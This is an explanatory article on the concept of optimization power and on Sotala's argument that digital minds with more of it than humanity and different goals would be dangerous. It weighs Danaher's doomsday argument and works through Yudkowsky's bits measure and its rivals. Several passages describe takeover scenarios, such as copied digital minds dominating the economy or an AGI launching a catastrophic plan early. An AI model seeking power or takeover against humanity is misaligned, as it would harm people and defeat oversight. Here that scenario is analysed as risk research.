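# Optimization power: how it differs from intelligence, and the danger of digital minds that have more of it than humanity and different goals

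## The claim that greater optimization power with different goals is dangerous

Optimization power is an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals. An agent is anything that acts toward a goal, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. An agent's optimization power includes its intelligence, its resources (such as money, computing hardware, energy and legal rights) and its allies, meaning other agents whose actions advance its goals, whether or not they share them. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) uses the term in this broad sense to express the worry that people may create minds on computers that come to have more optimization power than humanity and very different goals. Sotala was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

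### Digital minds

A digital mind, in Sotala's usage, is a mind that runs on a computer. One type is the upload, a mind that was originally human and now runs as software. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which engineers may build on computer science principles and which may resemble the human psyche little or not at all. AGI is called "general" to distinguish it from programs that excel at one thing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a chess program that beats the best human players but would fail badly at driving a car, whereas an AGI could do almost any task expertly.

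An upload starts with the goals of the person it came from, while an AGI starts with whatever goals its designers managed to give it, which may not be the ones they intended. A reason to worry about one therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

Uploads are still hypothetical. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* defines a brain emulation as a computer model built to reproduce, at some chosen level of detail, both the biological parts of a brain and the way they causally affect one another. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away", close to the mid-century date Sotala took from an earlier roadmap. When viral posts announced an uploaded fruit fly, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes the technology, published a denial, which is listed on its page *Advancing Research and Development for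 Whole Brain Emulation*.

"Digital mind" has also acquired a second meaning since 2012. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses it for computer systems capable of subjective experience. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 20 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2100. They warn that their sample may overrepresent people who think digital minds likely or important. These figures can't be used to predict when Sotala's digital minds will arrive, because his definition does not mention experience, and a program that felt nothing could still pursue a goal and get in people's way.

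### From intelligence to optimization power

Sotala bases his term on the definition of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The two computer scientists wanted a concept that would fit humans, dogs and machines, so they looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common. The psychologists treat intelligence as a property of an individual who deals with an environment, and they tie it to success at some goal. They also stress learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter therefore write that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their definition does not mention reasoning, planning or memory, because they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and leave open which ones produce it. *On the universal definition of intelligence*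 (2026) still ranks this definition among the closest to a consensus.

A coin game, one of Legg and Hutter's own examples, helps to show what Sotala adds. In each round the player guesses how many of two fifty-cent coins will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time, which is right in half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, "one" wins only 18 percent of rounds and "two" wins 81 percent. A player intelligent enough to notice the bias and switch raises the average takings from 18 cents a round to 81. A less intelligent player also collects 81 cents if a friend who has studied the coins whispers "two". A rich player who hires people to repeat that guess at a hundred tables takes in 81 dollars a round before wages.

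The friend and the money do not make anyone more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition scores an agent across many environments, and the friend is absent from most of them, so the friend's help adds little to the score. Sotala includes such help in optimization power, which he calls a generalization of intelligence that also depends on an agent's allies and resources, "as well as its ability to obtain more of them". Because of that ability, a player who puts each evening's winnings into more tables has more optimization power than the first evening's winnings suggest. Similarly, an inventory of what a digital mind has on the day it is created would miss its ability to gain more.

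Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Legg and Hutter quote John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes the non-computational part. The Center on Long-Term Risk adopts Legg and Hutter's wording but interprets it as the ability to achieve goals, all things considered, which is close to Sotala's broader notion. The most likely source of confusion is Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which Sotala cites for the term "optimization power". The paper uses the term for roughly what Legg and Hutter's sentence describes and doesn't mention allies or wealth. A brilliant program on a single computer, with no network connection and no one willing to act on its advice, might have more optimization power than any human in Muehlhauser and Helm's sense but very little in Sotala's.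 Sotala's danger claim does not apply to such a program until it gains more optimization power in his sense.

### "Superintelligence" and "superoptimizer"

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about optimization because they thought "superintelligence", the usual word for a machine much smarter than the smartest human, was misleading. Psychologists have found that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful, reliable and socially competent, and see it as the opposite of dishonesty. In Chinese studies, the concept also includes modesty. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, the habit of drawing conclusions from one's feelings about a thing. People like intelligence, so they expect other likeable traits to come with it.

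Specialists also infer morality from intelligence. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than humans, and offered as partial evidence that criminality in humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that this correlation probably arises from features of human brains and societies that a machine need not share. They therefore prefer the term "machine superoptimizer" for a machine, sentient or not, that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. If its goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, it will be very good at making them, but that skill doesn't imply that it will be honest, decide at some point that there are enough paperclips, or be moved by a moral argument.

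Saying "optimization power" instead of "intelligence" removes a bad reason to expect a digital mind to behave well, but it is no reason to expect the opposite, since a capable optimizer could have honesty among its goals. The term also applies less well to uploads, which Muehlhauser and Helm set aside in their chapter. An upload of an honest person would presumably start out honest, for the same reasons the person was.

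### Optimization without a mind like ours

A process can steer the world effectively without understanding or wanting things as people do. Natural selection is the standard example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described optimization in 2008 as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. In his essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he imagines taking a car apart and jumbling the pieces at random, which would almost never yield anything that travels. A cat is improbable in the same way, yet no one designed it. It arose because variants that copied themselves more efficiently repeatedly became more common over a very long time. Yudkowsky calls selection an accidental optimization process and stresses that it is a poor one, because it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent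 parts in an afternoon. He adds that calling either evolution or a human an optimizer is an approximation, because neither has fully consistent preferences.

Selection shows that optimization does not require a mind, but it is a poor model for the danger Sotala describes because it cannot plan around an opponent's next move.

A company can pursue profit for decades while its employees, directors and shareholders come and go, each with private aims, and no one person knows its whole strategy. Sotala discusses Bach's 2010 argument that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Bach concluded that AGI would make such organizations more powerful but would not bring a qualitative change. Sotala partly agrees, since an organization can work on more things at once by adding people. But it cannot make them think faster or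 redesign their minds. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, and smaller groups inside it tend to divert it toward their own goals. So far, every decision a company makes has also passed through people, any of whom may object, leak information or resign. A company staffed by digital minds might lack that check.

### What Sotala claims

Sotala argues that if people create digital minds that end up having "(as a group)" more optimization power than humanity, and goals very different from humanity's, "the consequences are likely to be considered very bad by most humans." He does not assert that these conditions will hold. He surveys advantages that digital minds might have, such as faster hardware and easy copying, but calls the extent to which they could realize them an open question. He goes further on goals, seeing a strong possibility that only a narrow range of them would lead to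 results that humans favor, because human preferences are complex and poorly understood. The claim does not specify extinction, though he mentions it elsewhere as a possible result of a sudden takeover.

Because of the words in parentheses, the claim doesn't require any single digital mind to outmatch humanity, or even one talented human. A very large number of middling minds could outmatch humanity together. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that copyable workers could come to dominate major portions of the economy, with each copy poor but the group rich. He says the group's ability to use its wealth would depend on how well its members could cooperate, and uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. The group's total wealth is therefore weak evidence that it could outmatch humanity, since digital minds with different goals would not act as a single force any more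 than people do.

The claim does not require a fast takeover. Sotala thinks a takeover within weeks or hours is a real possibility, but one that may have received too much attention. Digital minds could instead stay weak for years until a hardware or software breakthrough strengthened them, or rival coalitions could hold one another in check until something upset the balance.

Sotala also came to think that an AI could cause a catastrophe without having more optimization power than humanity, though he expects a very bad outcome if it does have more. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of advantage sufficient to put human society at catastrophic risk. For example, an AGI that launched its plan too early might kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over the world.

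### Danaher's reconstruction

In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's paper in an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and set out the wider argument that it serves. He calls it the "doomsday" argument. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. If some entity is vastly more powerful than humans, and its goals or values contradict or undermine theirs, doom for humans is likely to follow.
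2. Any greater-than-human AI that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than humans.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals or values that contradict or undermine human ones.
4. Therefore, if there is greater-than-human AI, doom for humans is likely.

Sotala's conditional corresponds to premise 1, but differences in wording affect how easy each is to defend. Danaher's premise concerns one entity with vastly more power than humanity and goals that contradict human goals, while Sotala's conditional concerns a group that needs only more power and "very different" goals. An AI that cared only about computing digits of pi would have very different goals from ours, but it wouldn't oppose any of ours, at least until it needed electricity that we also wanted. Defending Sotala's version of premise 1 therefore also requires showing that different goals would lead to conflict.

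Premise 2 depends on Danaher's Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that advanced AI would have decisive advantages over humans. He says that without it, an AI with hostile goals would be no more worrying than a hostile human. He thinks Sotala's list of advantages makes a reasonably powerful case for the thesis but is still "not quite enough", because the advantages must also be of the kind that could lead to doom. He wonders, for instance, whether perfect cooperation among AIs is as simple as it sounds, since even ant colonies cooperate imperfectly.

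The inference itself has a weakness, because all three premises contain the word "likely". If each "likely" means 70 percent, the chance that an AI is both vastly more powerful and opposed to human goals is between 40 percent, if the two features coincide as rarely as possible, and 70 percent, if they always occur together. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance of doom given both features yields 28 to 49 percent, which is too low to count as "likely". If each "likely" means 90 percent, the result is 72 to 81 percent. The conclusion as Danaher words it therefore needs premises much stronger than "more probable than not". A 28 percent chance of doom would still alarm most people, so showing that (4) is overstated does not show that there is little to fear.

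To improve these estimates, an assessor first has to estimate how much optimization the digital minds could do, on a scale that defines what "more" means, such as the one in bits that Yudkowsky proposed. The assessor then has to identify the sources of that power, since the minds can lose power that depends on human allies if those allies stop helping, but would keep their own skill at planning. The next step is to decide whether to compare the minds with one person, one company, or all of humanity together with the machines that still work for it. The assessor then has to work out what the minds would aim at and how low humans would rank the result. Judging whether harm would follow comes last, because it depends on whether minds with that much power and those aims would get their way against people trying to stop them.

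## Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky proposed his scale in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The scale scores a result by how unlikely one at least as good would have been without the agent. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that such a result was half as likely. Yudkowsky calls the score "optimization power", but "bits of optimization" is clearer because Sotala uses "optimization power" to mean an ability rather than a measure of a result.

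### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the agent's preference ordering, which is its ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better.
2. Fix the baseline, which is the probability that each outcome would have had if the agent had not acted. In the simplest case every outcome is equally likely, and the assessor only has to count them.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one.
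4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the sum and put a minus sign in front of it.

For an outcome x, with baseline probabilities p, this gives:

bits(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which mattmacdermott published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, has a simple example in which an agent gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so their total probability is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the third best about 1.4, and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the probabilities quickly become tiny. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

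Few actions guarantee a single outcome. The expected bits of an action are the average of the bits of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one:

expected bits of a = Σ q(x) × bits(x), where q(x) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a.

An action that is equally likely to lead to the best or the worst of the same eight outcomes has 1.5 expected bits. That is less than the 2 bits for getting the second best outcome for certain, but slightly more than the 1.4 bits for getting the third best for certain.

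Even without optimization, a random draw from the eight outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, because luck sometimes produces a good one. A single score of 1 or 2 bits is therefore weak evidence of optimization.

### The best of N random tries

According to a LessWrong wiki entry, a solution that would take a million random tries to match has 19.9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a million. Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), asked what exactly "a million random tries" means. One way to answer is to calculate the score of an agent that draws N outcomes from the baseline and keeps the best.

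Each draw has a tail probability, meaning the baseline chance of doing at least as well. If there are so many possible outcomes that ties hardly matter, a draw has a 10 percent chance of landing among the best 10 percent of outcomes, a 1 percent chance of landing among the best 1 percent, and so on. Its tail probability is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of the N draws has the smallest tail probability. N random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into N + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the smallest tail probability averages 1/(N + 1). The agent's score is then about log₂(N + 1), or roughly log₂ N for large N.

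The approximation is slightly low, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. The exact average score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln 2, which for large N is about log₂ N + 0.83. For a million tries, the average score is 20.8 bits.

In a blind search, doubling the number of tries adds only one bit, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten. A digital mind that merely guessed a thousand times faster than a person would therefore gain only about ten bits in the same amount of time. Reaching 100 bits by blind search would take about 10³⁰ tries, so an agent that reliably scores 100 bits must use a better method, such as one that rules out most of the possibilities without trying them.

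### Adding up scores and predicting results

Scores on independent problems add. If an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes on each of two unrelated problems, the chance of doing at least as well on both at random is 2/8 × 2/8, or 4/64, and the score is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The scores add only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem separately. If the agent instead cares about its total points, and each problem's outcomes are worth 1 to 8 points, two second-best results give 14. Six of the 64 combinations reach 14 or more, so the score falls to about 3.4 bits.

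Because bits add, a score also grows with the number of occasions. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 300 on a hundred, although it has become no better at puzzles. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game. An assessor should use a system's average score over many occasions to measure how capable it is. The total is the right measure of how much the system changed the world.

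An observer can also use bits to predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He can't guess which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but he can predict that they will arrive. Suppose the drive has ten intersections with three choices at each, and that 60 of the 59,049 possible routes reach the airport in time. Arriving in time then takes about 10 bits of optimization. An observer who knows where the friend wants to go, and that the friend can achieve about 10 bits on such a drive, can predict that they will arrive in time.

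Anyone facing a mind that plans better than they do is in this situation. Someone playing a stronger chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can still predict that they will lose.

Yudkowsky also wants to use the score as evidence that an optimizer exists, because it measures how surprising the result would be without one. One commenter on his essay objected that a high score supports this only if an optimizer would be reasonably likely to produce such a result. For example, if we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits and we find a result of 10 bits, that result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

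### Choosing a baseline

The same result can score very differently depending on the baseline. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the baseline treats all conceivable states of the world as equally likely, a person who ends up with a taco gets the same score in both places, though the one in the desert had to do much more.

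The two cases get different scores if the probabilities reflect the surroundings. If a visitor to Berkeley who made no effort would still end up with a taco one time in four, getting one scores 2 bits. If a passive person in the desert would end up with a taco only once in a million times, getting one there scores about 20 bits. But the assessor then has to know how unlikely tacos are in deserts. The commenter argued that finding the right default probabilities is the entire problem, because they already contain the information about which goals are hard to reach.

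"If the agent had not acted" can also refer to different baselines. Suppose an AI designs a drug, and without the AI a rival laboratory would have had an even chance of designing one as good. Against that baseline, the AI scores 1 bit. Against a molecule assembled at random, the same drug might score 50 bits or more. The first score measures the difference the AI made to the world, while the second measures how hard the drug was to find. To assess Sotala's argument, we also need to know what the AI could bring about while people were trying to prevent it. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a simple program may do extremely well when left alone but achieve almost nothing once competent opponents try to derail it.

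People measure optimization from what they could do without effort rather than from random noise, often without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that they give little credit to solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee, let alone a snail, would hardly ever find. He thought this explained why many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. The programs of the time did far better than chance, but they looked stupid because they did worse than what a person finds obvious.

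Another commenter objected that the baseline depends on what the observer knows. If you wrote a program and know where it will end up, its result doesn't surprise you, so it would seem to stop being an optimizer. The reply was that the baseline is what one would expect if there were no optimizer, regardless of what the observer actually believes. That answers the objection as stated, but it can be hard to work out what one would expect in that case. In the airport example, the observer has to ignore the driver's wish to reach the airport while keeping everything else they know about the city, so they must already have decided which part of the scene is the agent. The scale is therefore better for measuring an agent that someone has already identified than for finding one.

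### Bits are not stakes or difficulty

Yudkowsky describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set, so forcing it to the right position takes 1 bit. Anyone can think of a string of 100 digits and type it within a minute, yet doing so scores 332 bits, because a random string would match only one time in 10¹⁰⁰. If every whole-dollar fortune up to a trillion dollars were equally likely at the baseline, a person who came to own a trillion would score only about 40 bits.

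Armstrong objected that the scale measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. If an AI's solution took ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but was only slightly better, he wrote, that AI "is not one to fear." Some commenters replied that the small improvement is due to the problem, not a flaw in the scale. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. The commenters are right about what the scale measures, but their example supports Armstrong's point that a high score alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. Whether an AI that scores far more bits than people is dangerous may depend on how much difference better solutions make to the problem it is solving.

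The scale also doesn't always reflect how hard a result is to compute. Another commenter compared two tasks. In one, a program is given two numbers and must find a third that, added to the first, gives the second. In the other, it must assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and success then scores the same number of bits. But a pocket calculator can do the first, while nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of the second.

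A program that tries every possibility in turn would get the highest possible score if it had unlimited time. One way to avoid this is to score the whole system, including its hardware and deadlines, rather than the program in the abstract. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something achieves nothing if its search takes two years. Another way is to divide the bits by the resources used, which turns the score into a measure of efficiency.

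Yudkowsky accepts that bits don't match what impresses people. He thinks a measure of impressiveness would be a poor starting point because it would need a lot of information about humans, such as which shortcuts they see. He also doubts that anyone could calculate exact bits for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods against. An assessor therefore can't look up or compute the bits needed for something like taking over an economy.

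### Inferring preferences from the outcome

Scoring an agent requires knowing its preference ordering, which agents rarely state. An observer who assumes that the agent wanted whatever happened can give a high score to pure chance. If a coin is flipped 30 times and the observer then claims that a hidden mind wanted exactly the resulting string of heads and tails, that mind scores 30 bits, whatever the string is. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested evaluating an agent against all possible goals and keeping the one on which it scores highest, but then noticed that, by this method, every agent would appear to want the laws of physics to hold and to succeed perfectly.

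Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if stating its goal and its power shortens the description of the remaining observations by more bits than the statement takes. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 coin flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, so supposing that a hidden mind wanted that sequence saves nothing. If all 30 flips came up heads, "it wants heads" might take 5 bits, for a net saving of 25.

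Even then an optimizer is not the best explanation, because "this coin always comes up heads" is just as short and doesn't mention wanting. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is useful when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where it will end up, even if we interfere along the way. Unlike a two-headed coin, a driver who takes a different street when one is closed and still reaches the airport fits that description.

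An assessor of a digital mind should therefore infer its goals from some of the evidence and test them on the rest. Suppose an AI has acquired computing hardware three times. An assessor who concludes that it wants hardware and then scores it on those same three acquisitions has counted the evidence twice. The inference becomes informative if it predicts what the AI will do the fourth time, particularly when someone has blocked the easiest way to get more hardware.

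### Counting how much better an outcome is

A preference ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another. A utility function does, by giving each outcome a number. Muehlhauser and Helm picture the goals of a future AI as a utility function. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count as more optimization if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's scale gives both cases the same score.

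This can reverse the ranking of two actions when one is a gamble. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. An agent that tried to maximize its own bits would take the gamble and get less utility on average.

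The obvious repair is to use the utilities in the formula, but their scale is arbitrary. Utilities represent an agent's choices among gambles, and they represent the same choices if we add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A sensible measure should not depend on such changes. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Alex Altair looked for a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea and tried the rate at which expected utility changes, relative to its present size. Going from 10 to 20 is then an improvement of 100 percent. If we add 90 to every utility, the agent still wants the same things, but the same improvement goes from 100 to 110 and counts as 10 percent.

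*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility, above that minimum, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the arbitrary scale but makes the score depend on the worst outcome, even one that could never happen. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million lowers that share to almost exactly one third and raises the score to 1.58 bits. According to the post, this problem can make the score arbitrarily low, but under its definition the score instead approaches Yudkowsky's, which is also 1.58 bits for the best of three outcomes. In either case the measure is unsatisfactory, because adding an outcome with zero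 probability shouldn't change the score.

#### Wentworth's equivalence

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, connected utility to bits in another way. In information theory, an efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things and long descriptions to improbable ones, so that something with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. Wentworth's idea is to invent a model of the world in which outcomes are more probable the more the agent likes them. In base 2, an outcome with utility u(x) gets the probability 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The length of its description is then:

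−log₂ (2^u(x) / Z) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Since Z is the same for every outcome, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the expected description by exactly one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the expected length of the world's description, in a code that gives shorter descriptions to outcomes the agent prefers. If the agent wants a house, a finished house has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

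The equivalence is exact, but it does not supply a natural unit. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, moving from the worst outcome to the best shortens the description by 4 bits. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 doesn't change any of the agent's choices, but the same move now shortens the description by 8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra "bits" of one action over another are just extra units of utility on an arbitrary scale.

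#### An impossibility result

One can also start from the properties that a good measure should have and see what is left. Suppose that the measure takes the baseline, the probabilities that result from the agent's action and the agent's utility function, and that it should meet six requirements:

1. Small changes in the inputs never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number does not change the score.
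3. Adding a constant to all utilities does not change it.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility where the baseline had it.
5. An action with higher expected utility always has a higher score.
6. The score of a random mixture of two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each.

A measure meets all six if and only if it equals the action's gain in expected utility over the baseline, multiplied by some positive factor. The factor may depend on the baseline and the agent's preferences, but it must vary smoothly with them.

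The proof starts from requirement 6, which means that the score is an average of scores for single outcomes. By requirement 5, those scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utility function does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their scale and zero point. Requirement 4 then fixes the zero point.

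The gain in utility divided by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes meets all six requirements. But the result shows that any measure that meets them all is expected utility in another form. People looking for a theory of optimization comparable to information theory had hoped for more, though a clever choice of the rescaling factor might still be interesting.

Yudkowsky's measure meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 and fails the others. It fails requirement 1 because the score for the best of eight outcomes drops suddenly from 3 bits to 2 when the second best improves enough to tie with it. It fails requirement 4 because a blind draw scores more than zero, and requirement 5 because of gambles like the one between utilities 0 and 4.

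Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up requirement 6. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. He quantifies the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. An action gets no credit for disturbing the world more than necessary. With an additional rule for actions that make things worse, the measure meets the other five requirements. But the version for which there is a proof gives odd scores. If two outcomes are equally likely at the baseline, raising the chance of the better one to 90 percent scores 0.74 bits, raising it to 99 percent scores 2.33, and making it certain scores infinitely many. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for certainty.

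#### Whether a ranking is enough

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the search for a utility-based measure is a mistake, because optimization only means moving the world up an ordering, and utilities matter for agents, which have to choose between gambles. If outcomes A to E are ranked from worst to best, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether an agent should prefer a 30 percent chance of B and a 70 percent chance of D to a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of E. Natural selection involves no such choice, because variants simply arise and most of them die out.

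A ranking of states also makes it hard to assess an agent over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one can't add or average ranks across the steps of a process. One can only pick a particular step, such as the worst or the median, and that choice is arbitrary. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would permit averages, but the post calls that "an unjustified hack" because it assumes that the difference in value between adjacent states is always the same.

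The digital minds in Sotala's argument would act under uncertainty and over long periods, so their utilities matter for predicting what they will do. Bits still describe how narrow a target these minds hit, but they don't measure how much the minds gained or how much anyone else lost.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the main rival to Yudkowsky's scale. The formula puts their definition of intelligence into mathematics:

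Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer program could produce.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects half the possible reward in the first and none in the second adds 0.0625 to its score, while one that collects all the reward in the second and none in the first adds about 0.001.

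The formula avoids two of the difficulties with bits. The rewards come from the environment, so the assessor does not have to guess what the agent wants. The formula also gives a low score to a program that is brilliant at a single complicated task, which fits the ordinary meaning of intelligence better than a high bit count in one domain does. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to a comment that he does not identify intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and his essay defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization."

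But no algorithm can compute K for every environment, so in practice one can only estimate the score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, so the formula has its own version of the baseline problem. And because the rewards come from outside, the score reflects how well an agent would pursue goals set for it, while Sotala's argument depends on what the agent would do with goals of its own.

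Wealth and allies can add many bits to an agent's optimization power, though they add little to its score on this formula, as with the coin player's friend. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson commented that it was not yet clear how the quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. This overlap is a problem for a definition of intelligence but not for Sotala's broader notion. A person who hires an architect and a building crew gets a house that random events would almost certainly never produce, and the house scores the same number of bits whether its owner was clever, rich or well connected.

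## Separating intelligence from resources and allies

Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson was to take account of what an agent spends. When he defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, "optimization" is the score in bits, "cross-domain" means that the agent scores well on many kinds of problem, and "efficient" means that it uses few resources to do so. The simplest version is a ratio:

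intelligence = bits of optimization ÷ resources used

Suppose one person pays an architect and a crew $600,000 for a house, and a neighbor gets an equally good one for $300,000 because she found a better plan. Both houses represent the same number of bits of optimization, but the neighbor gets twice as many bits per dollar. Wealth alone doesn't raise an agent's bits per dollar, because we divide by the money it spends.

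### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) introduces the division with a story about a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". Hardware is also spent, so if two programs get the same result and one needs twice the hardware, that one deserves a lower score for intelligence.

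Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon later adopted Yudkowsky's definition. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay criticizing how podcast guests talk about superintelligence, says he does so because training and prior knowledge can make a system perform well on a task and hide how poorly it generalizes. Chollet therefore adjusts for experience much as Yudkowsky adjusts for computing time.

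To divide optimization power by resources, we need to know what counts as a resource. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) proposed that something is a resource if an agent can use it toward several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. Money and computing time are resources by this definition, but a theorem is not, because using it once leaves it intact. The commenter also concluded that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to save steel on today's batch, because it can use the steel tomorrow, but it has no reason to withhold any steel from paperclip production altogether.

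The ratio gives strange results even for very simple agents. A blind search with 1,024 random tries gains about 10 bits, or one bit for every 102 tries. With 1,048,576 tries it gains about 20 bits, or one bit for about every 52,000 tries. The ratio falls by a factor of 512, although the searcher uses the same method and is no less intelligent.

Yudkowsky soon conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. Blind search supports his view, since doubling the number of random tries from one trillion to two trillion raises the score only from about 40 bits to 41.

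### Hanson's production function

Hanson proposed using a production function instead. Economists use such functions to describe how much output results from given amounts of each input, such as how much wheat a farm produces from its land, labor and fertilizer. For a mind, the output would be its performance on a task, and the inputs would include its hardware, time and design features. One can then ask how much performance changes if one input changes and the others stay the same.

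For the blind searcher, the production function is roughly:

bits = log₂(number of tries)

The same formula holds for a thousand tries and for a million, so giving the searcher more tries doesn't make it look less clever. The formula also shows that extra tries help less when the searcher already has many. A thousand more tries add about one bit for a searcher that has 1,024 tries, but about 0.0014 bits for one that has 1,048,576.

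Suppose a cleverer searcher can tell in advance which 1 in 1,024 of the possibilities are the best, and guesses only among those. Its production function is 10 + log₂(number of tries), so it always gets 10 bits more than the blind searcher does from the same number of tries. The blind searcher needs 1,024 times as many tries to match it. Either the 10 bits or the factor of 1,024 is a reasonable measure of the insight's value. The ratio of bits to tries can wrongly rank the cleverer searcher below the blind one. A cleverer searcher with 1,048,576 tries gets 30 bits, or one for every 35,000 tries, while a blind searcher with 1,024 tries gets 10 bits, or one for every 102.

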